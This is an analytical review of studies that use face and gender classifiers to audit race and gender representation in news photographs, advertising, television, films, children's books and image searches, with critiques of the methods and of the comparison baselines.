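Ash and colleagues conclude that both outlets over-represented White people and under-represented Hispanic people relative to the US population, and showed Black and Asian people roughly in proportion. The result for White people depends on the comparison year, since non-Hispanic White people made up 69% of the population in the 2000 census and 58% in the 2020 census.

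The Hispanic figure has a more serious weakness. In the FairFace test, only about half of the faces that the classifier labelled Hispanic were labelled Hispanic in the dataset. Ash and colleagues find it reassuring that the errors cancelled out, leaving the total number of Hispanic labels nearly correct. But the test set, unlike news photographs, contained almost as many Hispanic faces as White ones. The classifier labelled 12% of White test faces as Hispanic. If it did the same with news photographs, where at least 60% of the people pictured are White, mislabelled White people alone would produce a Hispanic share of about 7%, which is the entire share reported for the *Times*. News photographs may be easier to classify than FairFace images, but there is little reason to trust this figure without a check on the news photographs themselves.

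White people were over-represented in every section except sport and world news, and most of all in politics, real estate and cars. Black people's near-proportional share overall came largely from the sports pages, and they were under-represented in almost every other section, especially technology, cars, real estate, science and politics. Asian people exceeded their population share in technology and science and fell below it in entertainment. Since the classifier did best on Black and Asian faces, its errors are unlikely to explain these patterns.

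Ibrahim and colleagues examined the same two outlets with a different classifier. They analysed 123,227 images of people from arts, food, sport and travel articles published from 2012 to 2022. The classifier combined two kinds of embedding and scored 75% for race on FairFace. On news images, it matched the majority view of five human coders 98% of the time for gender and 70% for race.

Their results mostly agree with those of Ash and colleagues. White people were a large majority in every subject area. Black people made up 33% of Fox's sports images and 25% of the *Times*'s, far more than in the other three areas. The *Times* showed minority groups more often than Fox in 13 of 20 comparisons by group and subject area, while Fox was ahead in only one, for Black people in sport. Asian, Black and Middle Eastern people also appeared in larger images in the *Times* than at Fox, after an adjustment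 for each outlet's usual image sizes.

The two studies differ on Hispanic people. Ash and colleagues found a higher share at Fox, while Ibrahim and colleagues found no subject area where Fox was significantly ahead. The choice of sections could explain the difference, because the later study left out politics, US news and world news, where most immigration stories would run. Fox also had a site for Latino readers, Fox News Latino, and Ash and colleagues list "foxnewslatino" among the ten nouns that best predicted Hispanic faces.

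The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both classifiers learned race from the same FairFace labels and could share the same mistakes. Neither had an "unclear" label, which Girrbach and colleagues' classifier gave to more than half of the people it found in web images.

Hong and colleagues did not classify race, because they knew of no model that could do it accurately from appearance. They suggested identifying well-known people and looking up the race those people report for themselves. They also tracked individual photographs in coverage of one racially charged story. In February 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watchman, shot dead Trayvon Martin, a Black 17-year-old. In the first week all three channels used the same picture of Martin. Later they favoured different pictures, a change that counting faces by race would not have detected. CNN most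 often showed him smiling in a blue hat, Fox used a photograph in which he was not smiling, and MSNBC used the black-and-white picture in a hooded top that protesters had adopted.

### Crime, poverty and immigration

Ash and colleagues next asked whether the faces changed with the subject of the article. They counted an article as being about crime if it contained any of 14 words, such as "murder", "fraud" or "prison". An article was about poverty if it contained "poverty", and about immigration if it contained a word beginning with "immigra". They compared these articles with others from the same outlet and section, and adjusted for the month. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

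| Article mentions | Faces | *New York Times* | Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Black | +2.0 | +3.1 |
| Crime | White | −1.8 | −4.4 |
| Poverty | Black | +9.1 | +5.1 |
| Poverty | White | −12.5 | −13.6 |
| Immigration | Hispanic | +3.2 | +7.1 |
| Immigration | White | −4.6 | −7.2 |

The largest link by far is with poverty. Black people's average share across all articles was about 12%, so nine more points is a large increase. The link with crime is small, though it is statistically significant at both outlets and stronger at Fox. Ash and colleagues' estimates do not support their claim that Fox is more likely than the *Times* to illustrate poverty with White people. The drop in White faces was slightly larger at Fox, and the difference between the outlets was not statistically significant.

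Real differences in poverty, arrests or migration could produce links like these without any stereotyping in the choice of pictures. Ash and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they could not decide which real-world figures to compare against. They argue that the gap between the two outlets is more informative, because both report on the same country. This argument has some merit, but the outlets also choose different stories. A newspaper that covers famine abroad will show different faces under "poverty" from one that covers welfare policy at home.

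The method also doesn't distinguish the roles of the people pictured. A Black face beside a crime story could belong to a suspect, a victim, a judge or a senator. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to separate some of these roles by using GPT-4 to identify the race of any victim and perpetrator from each article's text. When the victim was Black, the perpetrator was White in 92% of the *Times*'s articles and 76% of Fox's. Stories about police killings, racist attacks and slavery contributed to these figures. Because this analysis didn't include the images, it doesn't show whose photograph the editors chose, but it suggests that many Black faces in crime coverage may be those of victims.

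Ibrahim and colleagues used software to analyze the text of poverty articles from 2020 to 2022 and linked over 80% of Fox's to Black people, compared with roughly 40% of the *Times*'s. In images, however, Ash and colleagues found the stronger link at the *Times*. Both findings could be right, since the study periods overlap only slightly and an article can discuss one group while picturing another. The text software also had to assign each article to one of six racial groups, which is a crude way to describe a story about poverty.

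### Pictures and jobs

Jobs, unlike crime or poverty, have official statistics on how many workers come from each group. Ash and colleagues searched their articles for nearly 9,000 job titles and used a regression to estimate how strongly a mention of each job was associated with faces from each group. They reduced the estimates that were based on little data.

The study found that the news associated "hockey player" with White faces, "basketball player" with Black faces, "farm worker" and "garbage collector" with Hispanic faces, and "materials engineer" and "chief pilot" with Asian faces. According to its summary, the news associates Black and Hispanic people with low-skill jobs and Asian people with high-skill ones. The full lists of the ten strongest associations are more mixed. "Middle school principal" is at the top for Black people, and the lists also include "cardiac sonographer" for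 Hispanic people, "office clerk" for Asian people and "locker room attendant" for White people.

To find out whether the pictures only reflected who does each job, the researchers used two measures from 2019 US employment data. One was the group's share of the workers in a job. The other, which they call representativeness, shows how typical the job is of the group:

representativeness = (share of the group's workers who do the job) ÷ (share of all other workers who do it)

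Suppose a town has 1,000 Black workers and 9,000 others, and 30 of the Black workers and 90 of the others are postal clerks. Black people make up 25% of the clerks, but 3% of Black workers do the job compared with 1% of the others, so the job's representativeness for Black workers is 3. Psychologists have found that people exaggerate such differences, so someone in this town might come to picture a postal clerk as Black even though three quarters of the clerks are not.

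Ash and colleagues found that the more representative a job was of a group, the more strongly mentions of the job were associated with images of that group's faces. The link was statistically significant for women and for White, Black and Asian people, but not for Hispanic people. After they controlled for the group's share of the job, the link remained for women and for White and Black people, and was strongest for Black people. They conclude that stereotypes affect the choice of pictures beyond the effect of real employment.

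That conclusion goes further than the method allows, because one measure can be calculated from the other:

representativeness = [share ÷ (1 − share)] × (number of other workers ÷ number of workers in the group)

For the postal clerks, this is (0.25 ÷ 0.75) × (9,000 ÷ 1,000), which again gives 3. The last part of the formula is the same for every job, so two jobs with the same share of Black workers always have the same representativeness. The regression therefore can't hold real employment constant while varying the stereotype. It can only detect whether the link between employment and pictures is a straight line or a curve that gets steeper in jobs where the group is most concentrated. Such a curve would be consistent with exaggeration by picture editors, but it could have other causes. A more direct test would take news photographs of people known to be nurses, for example, and compare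 the share who are Black with the share of nurses in hospitals who are Black.

### Who writes and edits the articles

Ash and colleagues also looked at whether the journalists' gender and ethnicity were related to the pictures. They could do this only for the *New York Times*, where they inferred the gender of more than 100,000 authors from first names and their ethnicity from surnames. They could not reliably identify Black authors this way, most of whom were probably classified as White.

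Within the same section, and after adjustment for the month, women's share of faces was 5.6 percentage points higher in articles by women. The Hispanic share was 4 points higher in articles by writers with Hispanic names, and the Asian share was 8 points higher in articles by writers with Asian names. That 8-point difference is larger than the Asian share of all faces in the *Times*. The researchers used captions to rule out that these were pictures of the writers themselves.

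The researchers attribute the differences to the author's identity, but how stories are assigned could produce the same pattern. A reporter with a Chinese surname may be more likely to work in Beijing, and articles from Beijing mostly picture Chinese people. Comparing authors within the world section does not remove this difference in assignments. To show that authors influence pictures, the researchers would need to compare reporters who cover the same events.

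The evidence on editors avoids some of this problem because it tracks each section as its editors change. A research assistant recorded the editors' gender and ethnicity from photographs. When the share of White editors in a section rose by 10 percentage points, the White share of the faces rose by about 0.8 points. The estimate for Hispanic editors was similar, but it rests on very few people, since on average 93% of section editors were White and almost none were Hispanic. Ash and colleagues suggest that a more diverse newsroom could help correct under-representation, though if their estimates are right, it would help only a little.

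### When broadcasters count for themselves

French law requires broadcasters to report how many women and men appear in their programmes. Doukhan, Dodson and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation in TV and Radio*, compared these reports with automatic measurements of the same broadcasts. They covered 26 television channels and 15 radio stations in May and October 2023, a total of 31,787 hours. Software estimated women's share of speaking time, of the first names mentioned and, on television, of the faces. It checked one frame per second and ignored faces less than a tenth of the height of the screen. The face classifier, which also learned from FairFace, was 95.3% accurate on gender. These are women's shares on television:

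| Programme type | Broadcasters' reports | Faces | Speech | First names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 42.6% | 33.1% | 37.1% | 30.4% |
| Entertainment | 44.0% | 46.7% | 36.0% | 43.1% |
| Magazines and documentaries | 46.7% | 45.0% | 38.3% | 39.1% |
| Sport | 21.5% | 12.0% | 11.4% | 10.9% |

The broadcasters' reports gave a higher figure than the software in every case except faces in entertainment programmes. The reports include only people who speak in a studio and count each of them once, so the gap could arise without any misreporting. If a woman presents a bulletin and interviews a man and another woman, and the rest of the programme shows male ministers at a summit, the broadcaster would report two women out of three people, while the software would find mostly men. The same difference in counting could also explain the sports figures, since a woman in the studio may introduce two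 hours of men's football.

Hand counts can also find a lower share of women than software does. Doukhan and colleagues mention an earlier study of 36 hours of French news in which this happened, with people following the Global Media Monitoring Project's much fuller coding rules. The rule about whom to count evidently affects the result more than whether a person or a machine does the counting.

Both Jia and colleagues and the French study of television news found that women were seen more than they were named. Names were the lowest of the French figures for news, at 30.4%, and even that may be too high, since other research has found that people refer to women by first name more often than they do men. French viewers also heard women more than they saw them. The researchers checked 200 short news programmes and found many female journalists who described the news off screen while the pictures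 showed men. This result doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because "heard" in the title of their earlier study meant named in the text.

Events can also shift the balance. The regulator had chosen May and October in the hope of avoiding major news, but the war between Israel and Hamas began on 7 October 2023. Women's share of faces in television news then fell by 3.3 points on public channels and 0.8 points on private ones. Advertisements, by contrast, can raise women's share. On the channels where the team knew the times of the commercial breaks, women were 47.9% of the faces in advertisements and 40.2% in programmes. The team removed the breaks on those channels but had no timings for the rolling news channels, so its figures for women there may be too high.

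### Comparing the results

| Study | Images | What the figure measures | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues | *New York Times*, 2000–2020 | Average share per article | 29% |
| Ash and colleagues | Fox News website, 2000–2020 | Average share per article | 28% |
| Hong and colleagues | US cable news, 2010–2019 | Share of faces, sampled every three seconds | 29% |
| Jia and colleagues | English-language news sites, 2014–2015 | Share of faces in lead images | 30% |
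| Lam and colleagues | US outlets on Facebook, 2018 | Share of faces | 33% |
| Doukhan and colleagues | French television news, 2023 | Share of larger faces, sampled every second | 33% |

These shares are close even though the researchers used different detectors, classifiers and kinds of media, so a single faulty classifier could not have produced all of them. The table does not show that the share rose from 28% to 33% over time, because the newer studies covered different outlets and the French team dropped the small faces that Hong and colleagues kept. The American studies are also less independent than they seem, because all of them include Fox News.

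The most recent pictures in these audits are from October 2023. The Global Media Monitoring Project's hand count is more recent, from May 2025, but its figure of 29% for news websites includes people who were not pictured.

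## What have audits of advertising, film, television drama and children's books found?

News photographers can only picture the people who are there, but advertisers, casting directors and illustrators decide who appears. Counts of their work are therefore better evidence of the makers' choices than counts of news images are. Several of the best-known audits depended on money or software from companies with an interest in the subject.

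### Brand images on social media

An and Kwak studied 85,957 images from 73 consumer brands that originated in the United States. They collected everything on each brand's main Instagram or Facebook account up to November 2017 and treated all of it as advertising. For each group, they measured how often it appeared, how often it appeared alongside the other gender, and how much it smiled.

The brands differed widely in the gender and race of the people they pictured. More than 90% of the people in Victoria's Secret's images were women. Cosmetics, retail and insurance brands showed the highest proportions of women, and car, drinks and transport brands the lowest. Asian and Black people together made up 49% of the people in Nike's Facebook images but 5% of those in Expedia's Instagram images.

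| | Instagram | Facebook | US census |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 74.2% | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Asian | 16.8% | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| Black | 8.9% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

Face++ offered only three racial labels, Asian, Black and White, so An and Kwak recalculated the census shares using only those groups. The software still had to give Latino models one of these labels, and the study doesn't report which ones they received. Asian people appeared far more often than their share of the US population would predict, perhaps because the brands also sell in Asia. Black women were only 2.9% of the people pictured on Instagram and 3.6% of those on Facebook.

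The study gives conflicting figures on which platform is more racially diverse. The table implies that 25.7% of the people on Instagram and 20.7% on Facebook were Asian or Black. Elsewhere, An and Kwak give averages of 21.9% for Instagram and 28.1% for Facebook, and conclude that Facebook is more diverse. Both sets appear to be averages over the same brands, so they can't both be right.

Among pictures that showed women and men together, about 60% of the pairs on Instagram and 69% on Facebook were a White woman and a White man. That could happen simply because most of the models were White. To check, An and Kwak shuffled the models at random among the pictures 1,000 times, keeping the number of women and men in each picture the same. They then calculated a score for each type of pair:

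z = (actual number of pairs − average number after shuffling) ÷ standard deviation after shuffling

If a brand showed 60 pairs of a White woman and a Black man, and shuffling gave an average of 80 with a standard deviation of 10, the score would be −2. For the typical brand, same-race pairs were more common than chance would produce, and pairs of a White and a non-White person were less common. An and Kwak see this as a sign of resistance to interracial relationships, but it could also come from campaigns shot for different countries or from pictures of families. Lighting might contribute too, since a dim photograph could make the software more likely to give everyone in it the same racial label.

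Women scored 55.6 out of 100 for smiling and men scored 42.8. Women also smiled more than men in news photographs. An and Kwak, who worked at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, used metrics that are easy to repeat, but Face++ is a commercial product. They did not check its accuracy on the brand images and relied instead on an earlier study they had co-written.

AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, found a similar White share, 73.9%, in 14,184 advertisements. White women alone accounted for 49.6%. Software classified 26% of Middle Eastern models, 16% of Black models and 12% of White models as angry, fearful or disgusted. Human coders need to check these emotion figures, because a classifier could misread some groups' expressions more often than others'.

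The team, from New York University Abu Dhabi, also tested viewers, which few auditors do. In one of five experiments with 400 people each, participants saw eight advertisements for luxury watches, with either only White models or a mix of Asian, Black, Latino and White ones. They then estimated how many households of a given race earned more than $500,000 a year. The researchers report that the mixed pictures reduced biased perceptions of minorities. Participants answered after a single viewing, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of years of advertising.

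### Screen time and speaking time in video

The actor Geena Davis founded the Geena Davis Institute in 2004 to campaign for better representation of women on screen. The institute later commissioned a tool, the Geena Davis Inclusion Quotient (GD-IQ), to measure how long women and men are seen and heard. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the tool, and engineers at the University of Southern California built it using Google's machine learning. The software divides a film into shots and labels the gender of the people on camera. It also detects speech and classifies each speaker as female or male.

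USC Viterbi's *How Often Are Women Seen/Heard on Screen?* (2016) reports the first results, which cover the 200 highest-grossing non-animated films of 2014 and 2015. In the 2015 films, men had 28.5% of screen time and women 16.0%, and the gap in speaking time was similar. The announcement says the tool measures some details more accurately than human coders can, but gives no error rate.

The institute and Google then applied Google's technology to more than 2.7 million videos that advertisers had uploaded to YouTube between January 2015 and March 2019. Davis presents the results for 51 markets, where the videos had more than 550 billion views. These are women's shares:

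| Sector | Screen time | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 58% | 54% |
| Consumer packaged goods | 55% | 52% |
| Health care | 52% | 49% |
| Education and government | 33% | 26% |
| Business and industrial | 29% | 21% |
| Automotive | 28% | 24% |
| All sectors | 44% | 40% |

The gender classifier was trained on images of people who had stated their own gender, unlike classifiers trained on FairFace, where strangers supplied the labels. It could still classify the people in the advertisements only by how they looked.

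Davis also reports that videos with at least as many female as male characters got 30% more views, and takes this as evidence of demand for inclusive advertising. But advertisers can pay for views on YouTube, so the difference may reflect how much they spent promoting each video. Google also sells the advertising space, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Software measured screen and speaking time, but the institute used people to study the characters' roles. According to Think with Google, the company's marketing site, 13 researchers coded 4,171 characters in 978 of the most-watched advertisements. Nearly 40% of the characters were people of colour. In advertisements with mostly American viewers, 31% were people of colour and only 6% were Latino. Characters of colour were nearly three times as likely as White characters to appear as leaders, and Latino characters were nearly three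 times as likely as others to appear partly nude. The coders judged race partly from context, such as a character's family, which a classifier cannot use if it sees only a cropped face.

### Advertising audits from 2025 and 2026

The longest series of figures covers advertisements that won or made the shortlist in two film categories at Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's main awards festival. The Geena Davis Institute's *Twenty Years of Diverse Representation in Advertising* (2026) reports that women's share of prominent characters rose from 33.9% in 2006 to 47.6% in 2021, then fell to 41.5% in 2025. The share of people of colour rose from 25.9% in 2006 to 51.5% in 2025. Characters aged 60 or over made up 9.7% in 2025. The institute used machine learning, supplied by the company Alltold, only to analyse gender expression in the 2024 and 2025 entries.

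In an earlier study of the same festival, in 2017, the institute and the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson analysed more than 2,000 English-language entries. Google.org funded this study too, according to VML, the agency's successor. Men had about four times as much screen time as women and spoke about seven times as much, according to LBBOnline's *JWT Present Revealing Findings About Women's Representation in Advertising at Cannes Lions*. Women therefore had about 20% of the screen time, well below their share of prominent characters in any year for which the institute gives a figure. The two measures may differ because women's appearances were brief, or because the software and the human coders counted different people.

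CreativeX, a company that sells software for analysing advertisements, audited a 2024 sample of 940,000 advertisements representing $5.9 billion in media spending, according to its *Women drive the economy but are still overlooked in advertising*. CreativeX's *Gender in Advertising 2025 Report* (2025) says that 71% of the women in the sample appeared in domestic or family settings, and that only 1.2% of the women were older.

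The trade publication Digiday reports that 33% of all characters in CreativeX's 2024 data had the lightest skin tones and 10% had the deepest, down from 17% in 2022. Characters with the lightest tones also received four times as much advertising spending as those with the deepest. If that figure compares total spending, most of the gap exists because there were 3.3 times as many characters with the lightest tones, and they received only about 20% more spending per character. CreativeX's published summaries give no accuracy figures, and its clients' advertisements may not be typical of the industry.

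### Popular television drama

Baruah, Bose and colleagues (2022), in *See It, Be It*, studied the ten most popular scripted broadcast shows in the United States for each year from 2010 to 2021. The institute led the study, Google Research provided the software and USC advised on the analysis. Three of the seven authors worked for Google.

The researchers took four episodes of each show per year: the second, the second-to-last and two chosen at random. Software searched the 440 hours of video for faces, sampling ten frames per second. It labelled each face as feminine or masculine, estimated the person's age, and rated their skin tone on the ten-tone Monk scale, which the team reduced to light, medium and dark. The table shows each group's estimated share of screen time, meaning its share of all the faces the software found.

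| | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, light skin | 32.4% | 29.5% |
| Women, medium skin | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| Women, dark skin | 0.3% | 6.9% |
| Men, light skin | 54.4% | 40.3% |
| Men, medium skin | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| Men, dark skin | 6.1% | 9.7% |

Women's total share of screen time rose from 34.7% to 41.8%, so men's lead shrank from about 31 percentage points to 16. *Using AI to study 12 years of representation in TV* (Singh, 2022), Google's own summary, says men still received "about 16 percent more screen time", but 16 is the gap in percentage points. Men received 39% more screen time than women, with 58.2% of the total against 41.8%.

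Light-skinned men lost the most screen time, and dark-skinned women, who had been almost absent in 2010, gained the most. But the sample has only ten shows a year, so a single new hit with a Black woman in the lead could account for much of that gain. The statistical model adjusts for shows that stay in the top ten for several years, but the sample still doesn't represent all of television.

The sharpest difference between women and men was in age. In 2021, characters who looked between 18 and 32 had three quarters of women's screen time. Men who looked between 33 and 59 had 28.5% of all screen time, compared with 8% for women in that age group. Women who looked over 60 had less than 1%. These are apparent ages, so the gap could come from casting, styling or classifier errors, and Baruah and colleagues provide no error rates that would help separate them.

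The software also estimated how often people on screen were speaking by checking whether their mouths moved. Dark-skinned women were speaking 16% of the time they were visible, dark-skinned men 20%, and light-skinned characters of either gender 24%. The gap may arise because shows often cast dark-skinned actors in minor roles, or because the software detects mouth movements less reliably on darker faces. The report doesn't test the second explanation. An outsider could check these findings by hand-coding a sample of the episodes.

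### Three decades of popular films

In *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies*, Mazières, Menezes and Roth (2020) analysed 3,776 films from 1985 to 2019. They wanted a broader measure of popularity than box-office sales, so they chose films that were shared on a file-sharing network and had detailed entries in the Internet Movie Database. They took one frame every two seconds and found nearly 10 million faces.

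The gender classifier, part of the commercial program Mathematica, was poor. When members of the researchers' institute checked 1,000 frames, only 65% of the faces labelled female belonged to women, while 84.5% of those labelled male belonged to men. The researchers used these rates to correct the totals:

women's share = 0.65 × (share labelled female) + 0.155 × (share labelled male)

If the software labelled half the faces female, the corrected female share would be about 40%. The researchers calculated separate error rates for each of four periods because the software mistook men for women more often in older films.

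The correction suits large groups of films but not individual titles, because it moves every film's score towards the middle. With the rates above, a film in which the software labelled every face male would still score 15.5% for women, and one in which it labelled every face female would score only 65%.

Women's average share was 27% in films from 1985 to 1998 and 44.9% in those from 2014 to 2019. If the checked frames were spread evenly over the periods, each period had about 250, which gives a margin of error of roughly five points, too small to explain the 18-point rise. The share of films passing the Bechdel test also rose, from 51% to 60%. To pass, a film must have two named women who talk to each other about something other than a man.

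The level of women's representation is less certain than the direction of change. In the top films of 2015, the GD-IQ study found that women had 16.0% of screen time and men 28.5%, which gives women about 36% of the combined total. AlDahoul and colleagues found that women's share of credited roles in American films peaked at 40.4% in 2019. Mazières and colleagues acknowledge that hand counts of top-grossing films had found little change over the years, and suggest that the choice of films may explain why their own results differ. They also point out that women could appear more often without speaking more.

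The researchers also looked at how films frame women and men, using only the latest period, where the classifier was most accurate. They tested for "face-ism", the tendency to show men's faces but women's bodies, and found almost none. The median face filled 3.8% of the frame, and the difference between men and women was 0.03 percentage points, with women's faces larger in some genres and men's in others. The classifier mislabelled about 22% of faces of each gender, which would hide nearly half of any true difference. Even twice 0.03 points, however, is negligible. When women and men were shown together, men's faces appeared higher in the frame, partly because the actors were taller. The clearest imbalance was in frames with a single face, 60% of which showed a man.

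AlDahoul and colleagues, by contrast, studied 103,085 posters for films in eleven languages and found that women were more likely than men to appear full length in every decade. GPT-4 with Vision described 4.5% of the women and 0.06% of the men as sensual or attractive. These findings are compatible with those of Mazières and colleagues on films, because a poster is a single image designed to sell the film, whereas a film has thousands of shots that follow the story. Mazières and colleagues also measured only faces, and warn that a proper test would measure bodies as well.

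The researchers worked for the CNRS, the French national research agency, and put their data online, so others can recheck their counts. That is not possible for most industry audits.

### A century of children's books

In *What We Teach about Race and Gender* (2023), Adukia, Eble and colleagues digitised 1,130 award-winning American children's books from 1923 to 2019. They compared "Mainstream" books, recognised by the Newbery or Caldecott awards for general literary or artistic merit, with "Diversity" books, which had received one of 17 awards for work about particular groups. Libraries lend the Mainstream books about four times as often as other children's books.

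More than 80% of a sample of the pictures were illustrations, and existing face detectors had been trained only on photographs. The characters might also be in profile, blue or not human at all. The team labelled 5,403 illustrated faces by hand and used them to retrain a Google model that could already recognise objects in photographs. This method, called transfer learning, needs far fewer examples than training a model from scratch. Of the areas the new detector marked as faces, 93.4% were faces, but it missed nearly one in four of the faces in the illustrations.

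The team measured skin colour separately from race, partly to capture colourism and partly because a computer can read the colour of every pixel on a page, whereas the race people assign to a face depends on the observer and the culture. The software isolated the skin in each face, discarded shadows and highlights, and gave the remaining colour a lightness score. This method suits illustrations better than photographs because the artist has chosen the colour, although ageing paper and scanning can still alter it.

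Characters' skin became darker over time in both the Mainstream and Diversity collections, but more slowly in the Mainstream books. In the 2010s, the Mainstream books had a mix of light, medium and dark skin similar to that of the Diversity books in the 1970s. Children had lighter skin than adults in both collections. Adukia and colleagues know of no biological reason for this, and suggest that illustrators may use brightness to convey innocence.

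They also report that characters of the same race had lighter skin in the Mainstream books. This finding is weaker because the race labels came from a classifier trained on photographs, which they acknowledge is less accurate on drawings. If it mislabels some White characters as Black, the "Black" group will look lighter than it is, and this error would have the greatest effect in the collection with the most White characters.

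The books' text provides firmer evidence about race, because the team looked up the famous people each book named and coded their race by hand. More than 90% of the famous people named in the Mainstream books were White. In the last three decades, Black people's share approached their share of the US population, but Latino people remained under-represented.

Women and girls made up 39% to 51% of the faces in Mainstream books, depending on the decade, with little change over time. They appeared less often in the text. In every collection except the one honouring books about women and girls, female words such as "she" and "queen" made up 34% to 45% of gendered words. Jia and colleagues found the same gap between pictures and text in news. Adukia and colleagues suggest that illustrators may add girls to pictures even when the author gives them no part in the story.

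The team published its code, so other researchers can run the same analysis on different books.

### Have producers changed what they make?

Davis credits more than a decade of the institute's advocacy for gender parity in American children's television. By 2019, women and girls had 55% of the screen time and 50% of the speaking time in the major shows that the institute studied. The institute shared its figures privately with the people who made the programs, so it may well have had some influence, but no comparison shows what would have happened without it. In the same article, Davis says that male leads still outnumbered female leads two to one in family films, with no improvement in ten years.

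Magazine covers have also changed. AlDahoul and colleagues found that White models filled more than 70% of the cover places on American *Vogue* in all but one year from 1970 to 2016, whereas Black models filled over a quarter between 2019 and 2023. The data contain no evidence linking this change to an audit.

The advertising industry has mostly reported interest in audits, not changes to advertisements. The food company Mars commissioned the institute to study gender in advertising, according to LBBOnline's *Mars releases findings on gender representation in advertising at Cannes Lions* (2019). An awards entry for Google's advertising studies, on the Cannes Lions site, says the series helped more than 50,000 people consider inclusion in their campaigns, a figure that counts readers.

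British rules forbid alcohol and gambling advertisers from giving a significant role to anyone who is, or seems to be, under 25, with narrow exceptions. For *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), the regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority, collected about 13,000 advertisements from the second half of 2025. Software found faces in 4,841 of them and flagged those in which someone might be under 30. Experts reviewed the flagged advertisements, using clues such as clothing and tagged university accounts, and judged 1.7% of the advertisements with faces to be clear breaches.

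The regulator upheld a formal case against one alcohol advertiser, which had featured university students prominently. The other advertisers in clear breach promised to check ages in future. The software only selected pictures for people to review, and the five-year margin reduced the risk of missing someone too young to appear. The audit secured commitments because it enforced an existing rule against named companies.

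Most audits are done after the work is finished. In *Toward Interactively Balancing the Screen Time of Actors*, Hoque, Saquib and colleagues (2020) designed a tool, Screen-Balancer, to show producers screen time figures during a live broadcast. A live studio has several cameras, and the producer chooses which one viewers see. Broadcasters often delay the signal by 7 to 10 seconds to allow censoring. Screen-Balancer uses a 10-second delay to classify the faces from each camera by gender and by light or dark skin. Bar charts then show the producer each group's screen time so far and how choosing each camera would change it.

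Twenty people, most of them YouTubers, used Screen-Balancer to produce three-minute simulated broadcasts from five video feeds. The average gap between women's and men's shares of screen time was 0.22 with an ordinary video switcher and 0.12 with the tool, a reduction the researchers put at 43%. The gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned people fell by 44%. A simpler version that showed only the running totals produced smaller reductions that were not statistically significant. Reviewers rated 16 of 20 videos made with the tool as coherent.

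The researchers had told participants to balance the groups in every version of the task, so the experiment shows that live counts help people who are already trying to do this. It does not show that the counts would persuade anyone to try. Three professional producers liked the idea, though one thought it would be less useful for news, which is often scripted. A gender studies academic asked what would stop someone from using the tool to make a programme less balanced, and Hoque and colleagues had no straightforward answer.

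The US National Science Foundation partly funded the project. The team used an openly available gender classifier and tested it on 1,000 faces from the project's videos, where it correctly classified 93% of men and 87% of women. At those rates, a broadcast with equal numbers of women and men would appear to be 53% male, and a producer who used the chart to balance the broadcast would give women slightly more than half of the screen time.

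## When does an imbalance count as bias?

Hoque and colleagues told Screen-Balancer's testers to aim for equal screen time. Auditors usually have no such instruction, so they must decide for themselves what the images should have shown. If women were 29% of the faces, an auditor who calls this bias has to compare it with another figure and argue that the images should have matched it. Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) write in *Perceptions in Pixels* that any assessment of bias needs a "normatively defensible baseline". In a media image audit, this is usually a comparison population, such as all residents or all workers in an occupation.

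### Four comparisons for one set of photographs

Suppose a newspaper printed 1,000 photographs of politicians last year, each showing one person, and 250 showed women. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| Comparison | Women's share | The newspaper's 25% is |
|---|---|---|
| All adult residents | 51% | 26 points too low |
| Equal shares | 50% | 25 points too low |
| All members of parliament | 35% | 10 points too low |
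| Politicians who took part in the events reported | 25% | accurate |

The case for comparing images with all residents is that the media serve the whole public. The comparison suits advertising and drama, whose makers can cast almost anyone. It suits photographs of politicians less well, because newspapers don't choose who holds office. The auditor also has to decide which country's residents to use. This was a problem for An and Kwak, because the brands they studied may have been selling to customers in Asia as well as the United States.

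A target of equal shares is nearly the same as one based on the resident population for gender, but not for race. If 6% of residents are Asian, the population target for Asian people is 6% of those pictured, while equal shares for five racial groups would make it 20%. Equal shares make most sense when a picture shows nobody in particular, such as a drawing of an engineer in a textbook. The illustrator could as easily draw a woman as a man, and children may take the drawing as a hint about who can be an engineer.

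Comparing images with the workforce is practical because governments publish the figures. The main objection is that images that match the workforce reproduce existing inequality. If 2% of plumbers are women, a set of pictures of plumbers with 2% women is accurate, but it may also discourage girls from considering the job. For news, the reply is that journalists must show who held office. If every minister at a summit was a man, an editor who made half the people in the summit pictures women would mislead readers about who made the decisions, including readers who object to all-male summits.

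This reply is convincing for the ministers, but much less so for the people an editor can choose, such as the economist who comments on the summit or the shopper who illustrates a story on inflation. The editor also chooses which events to cover. A newspaper that covers every cabinet meeting and no hearings on childcare could picture women in proportion to their attendance and still show few of them, because it chose events that few women attend. No official statistics exist for comparing the people pictured with the people present, so an auditor would have to list who took part in each event.

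### Checking image searches against the workforce

Searches for occupations are useful evidence because researchers can compare the results with labour statistics. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) reported on Google's top 100 images for each of 96 jobs. Three online workers labelled each image. The researchers then dropped searches that returned few people or mixed workers with their clients, which left 45 jobs.

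The researchers estimated that images of a job in which half the workers are women would show about 45% women. (Their reported odds ratio, 0.77, gives a figure nearer 44%.) They also found some evidence that the images exaggerated existing imbalances, so that a job with 75% men would have more than 75% men in its pictures. This finding is less certain because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

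*Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Wojcik and colleagues, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, used the same gender classifier as Pew's later study of Facebook news photographs. The team started with 239 jobs but kept only the 105 whose image searches reliably showed the workers. Most images for "physical therapist", for example, showed people receiving care. Across the 105 jobs, women were 40% of the people pictured and 46% of the workers. Women were under-represented in 57% of the jobs and over-represented in 42%. Some of the six-point gap may come from weighting, since each job contributed about 100 images whether it employed 100,000 people or several million.

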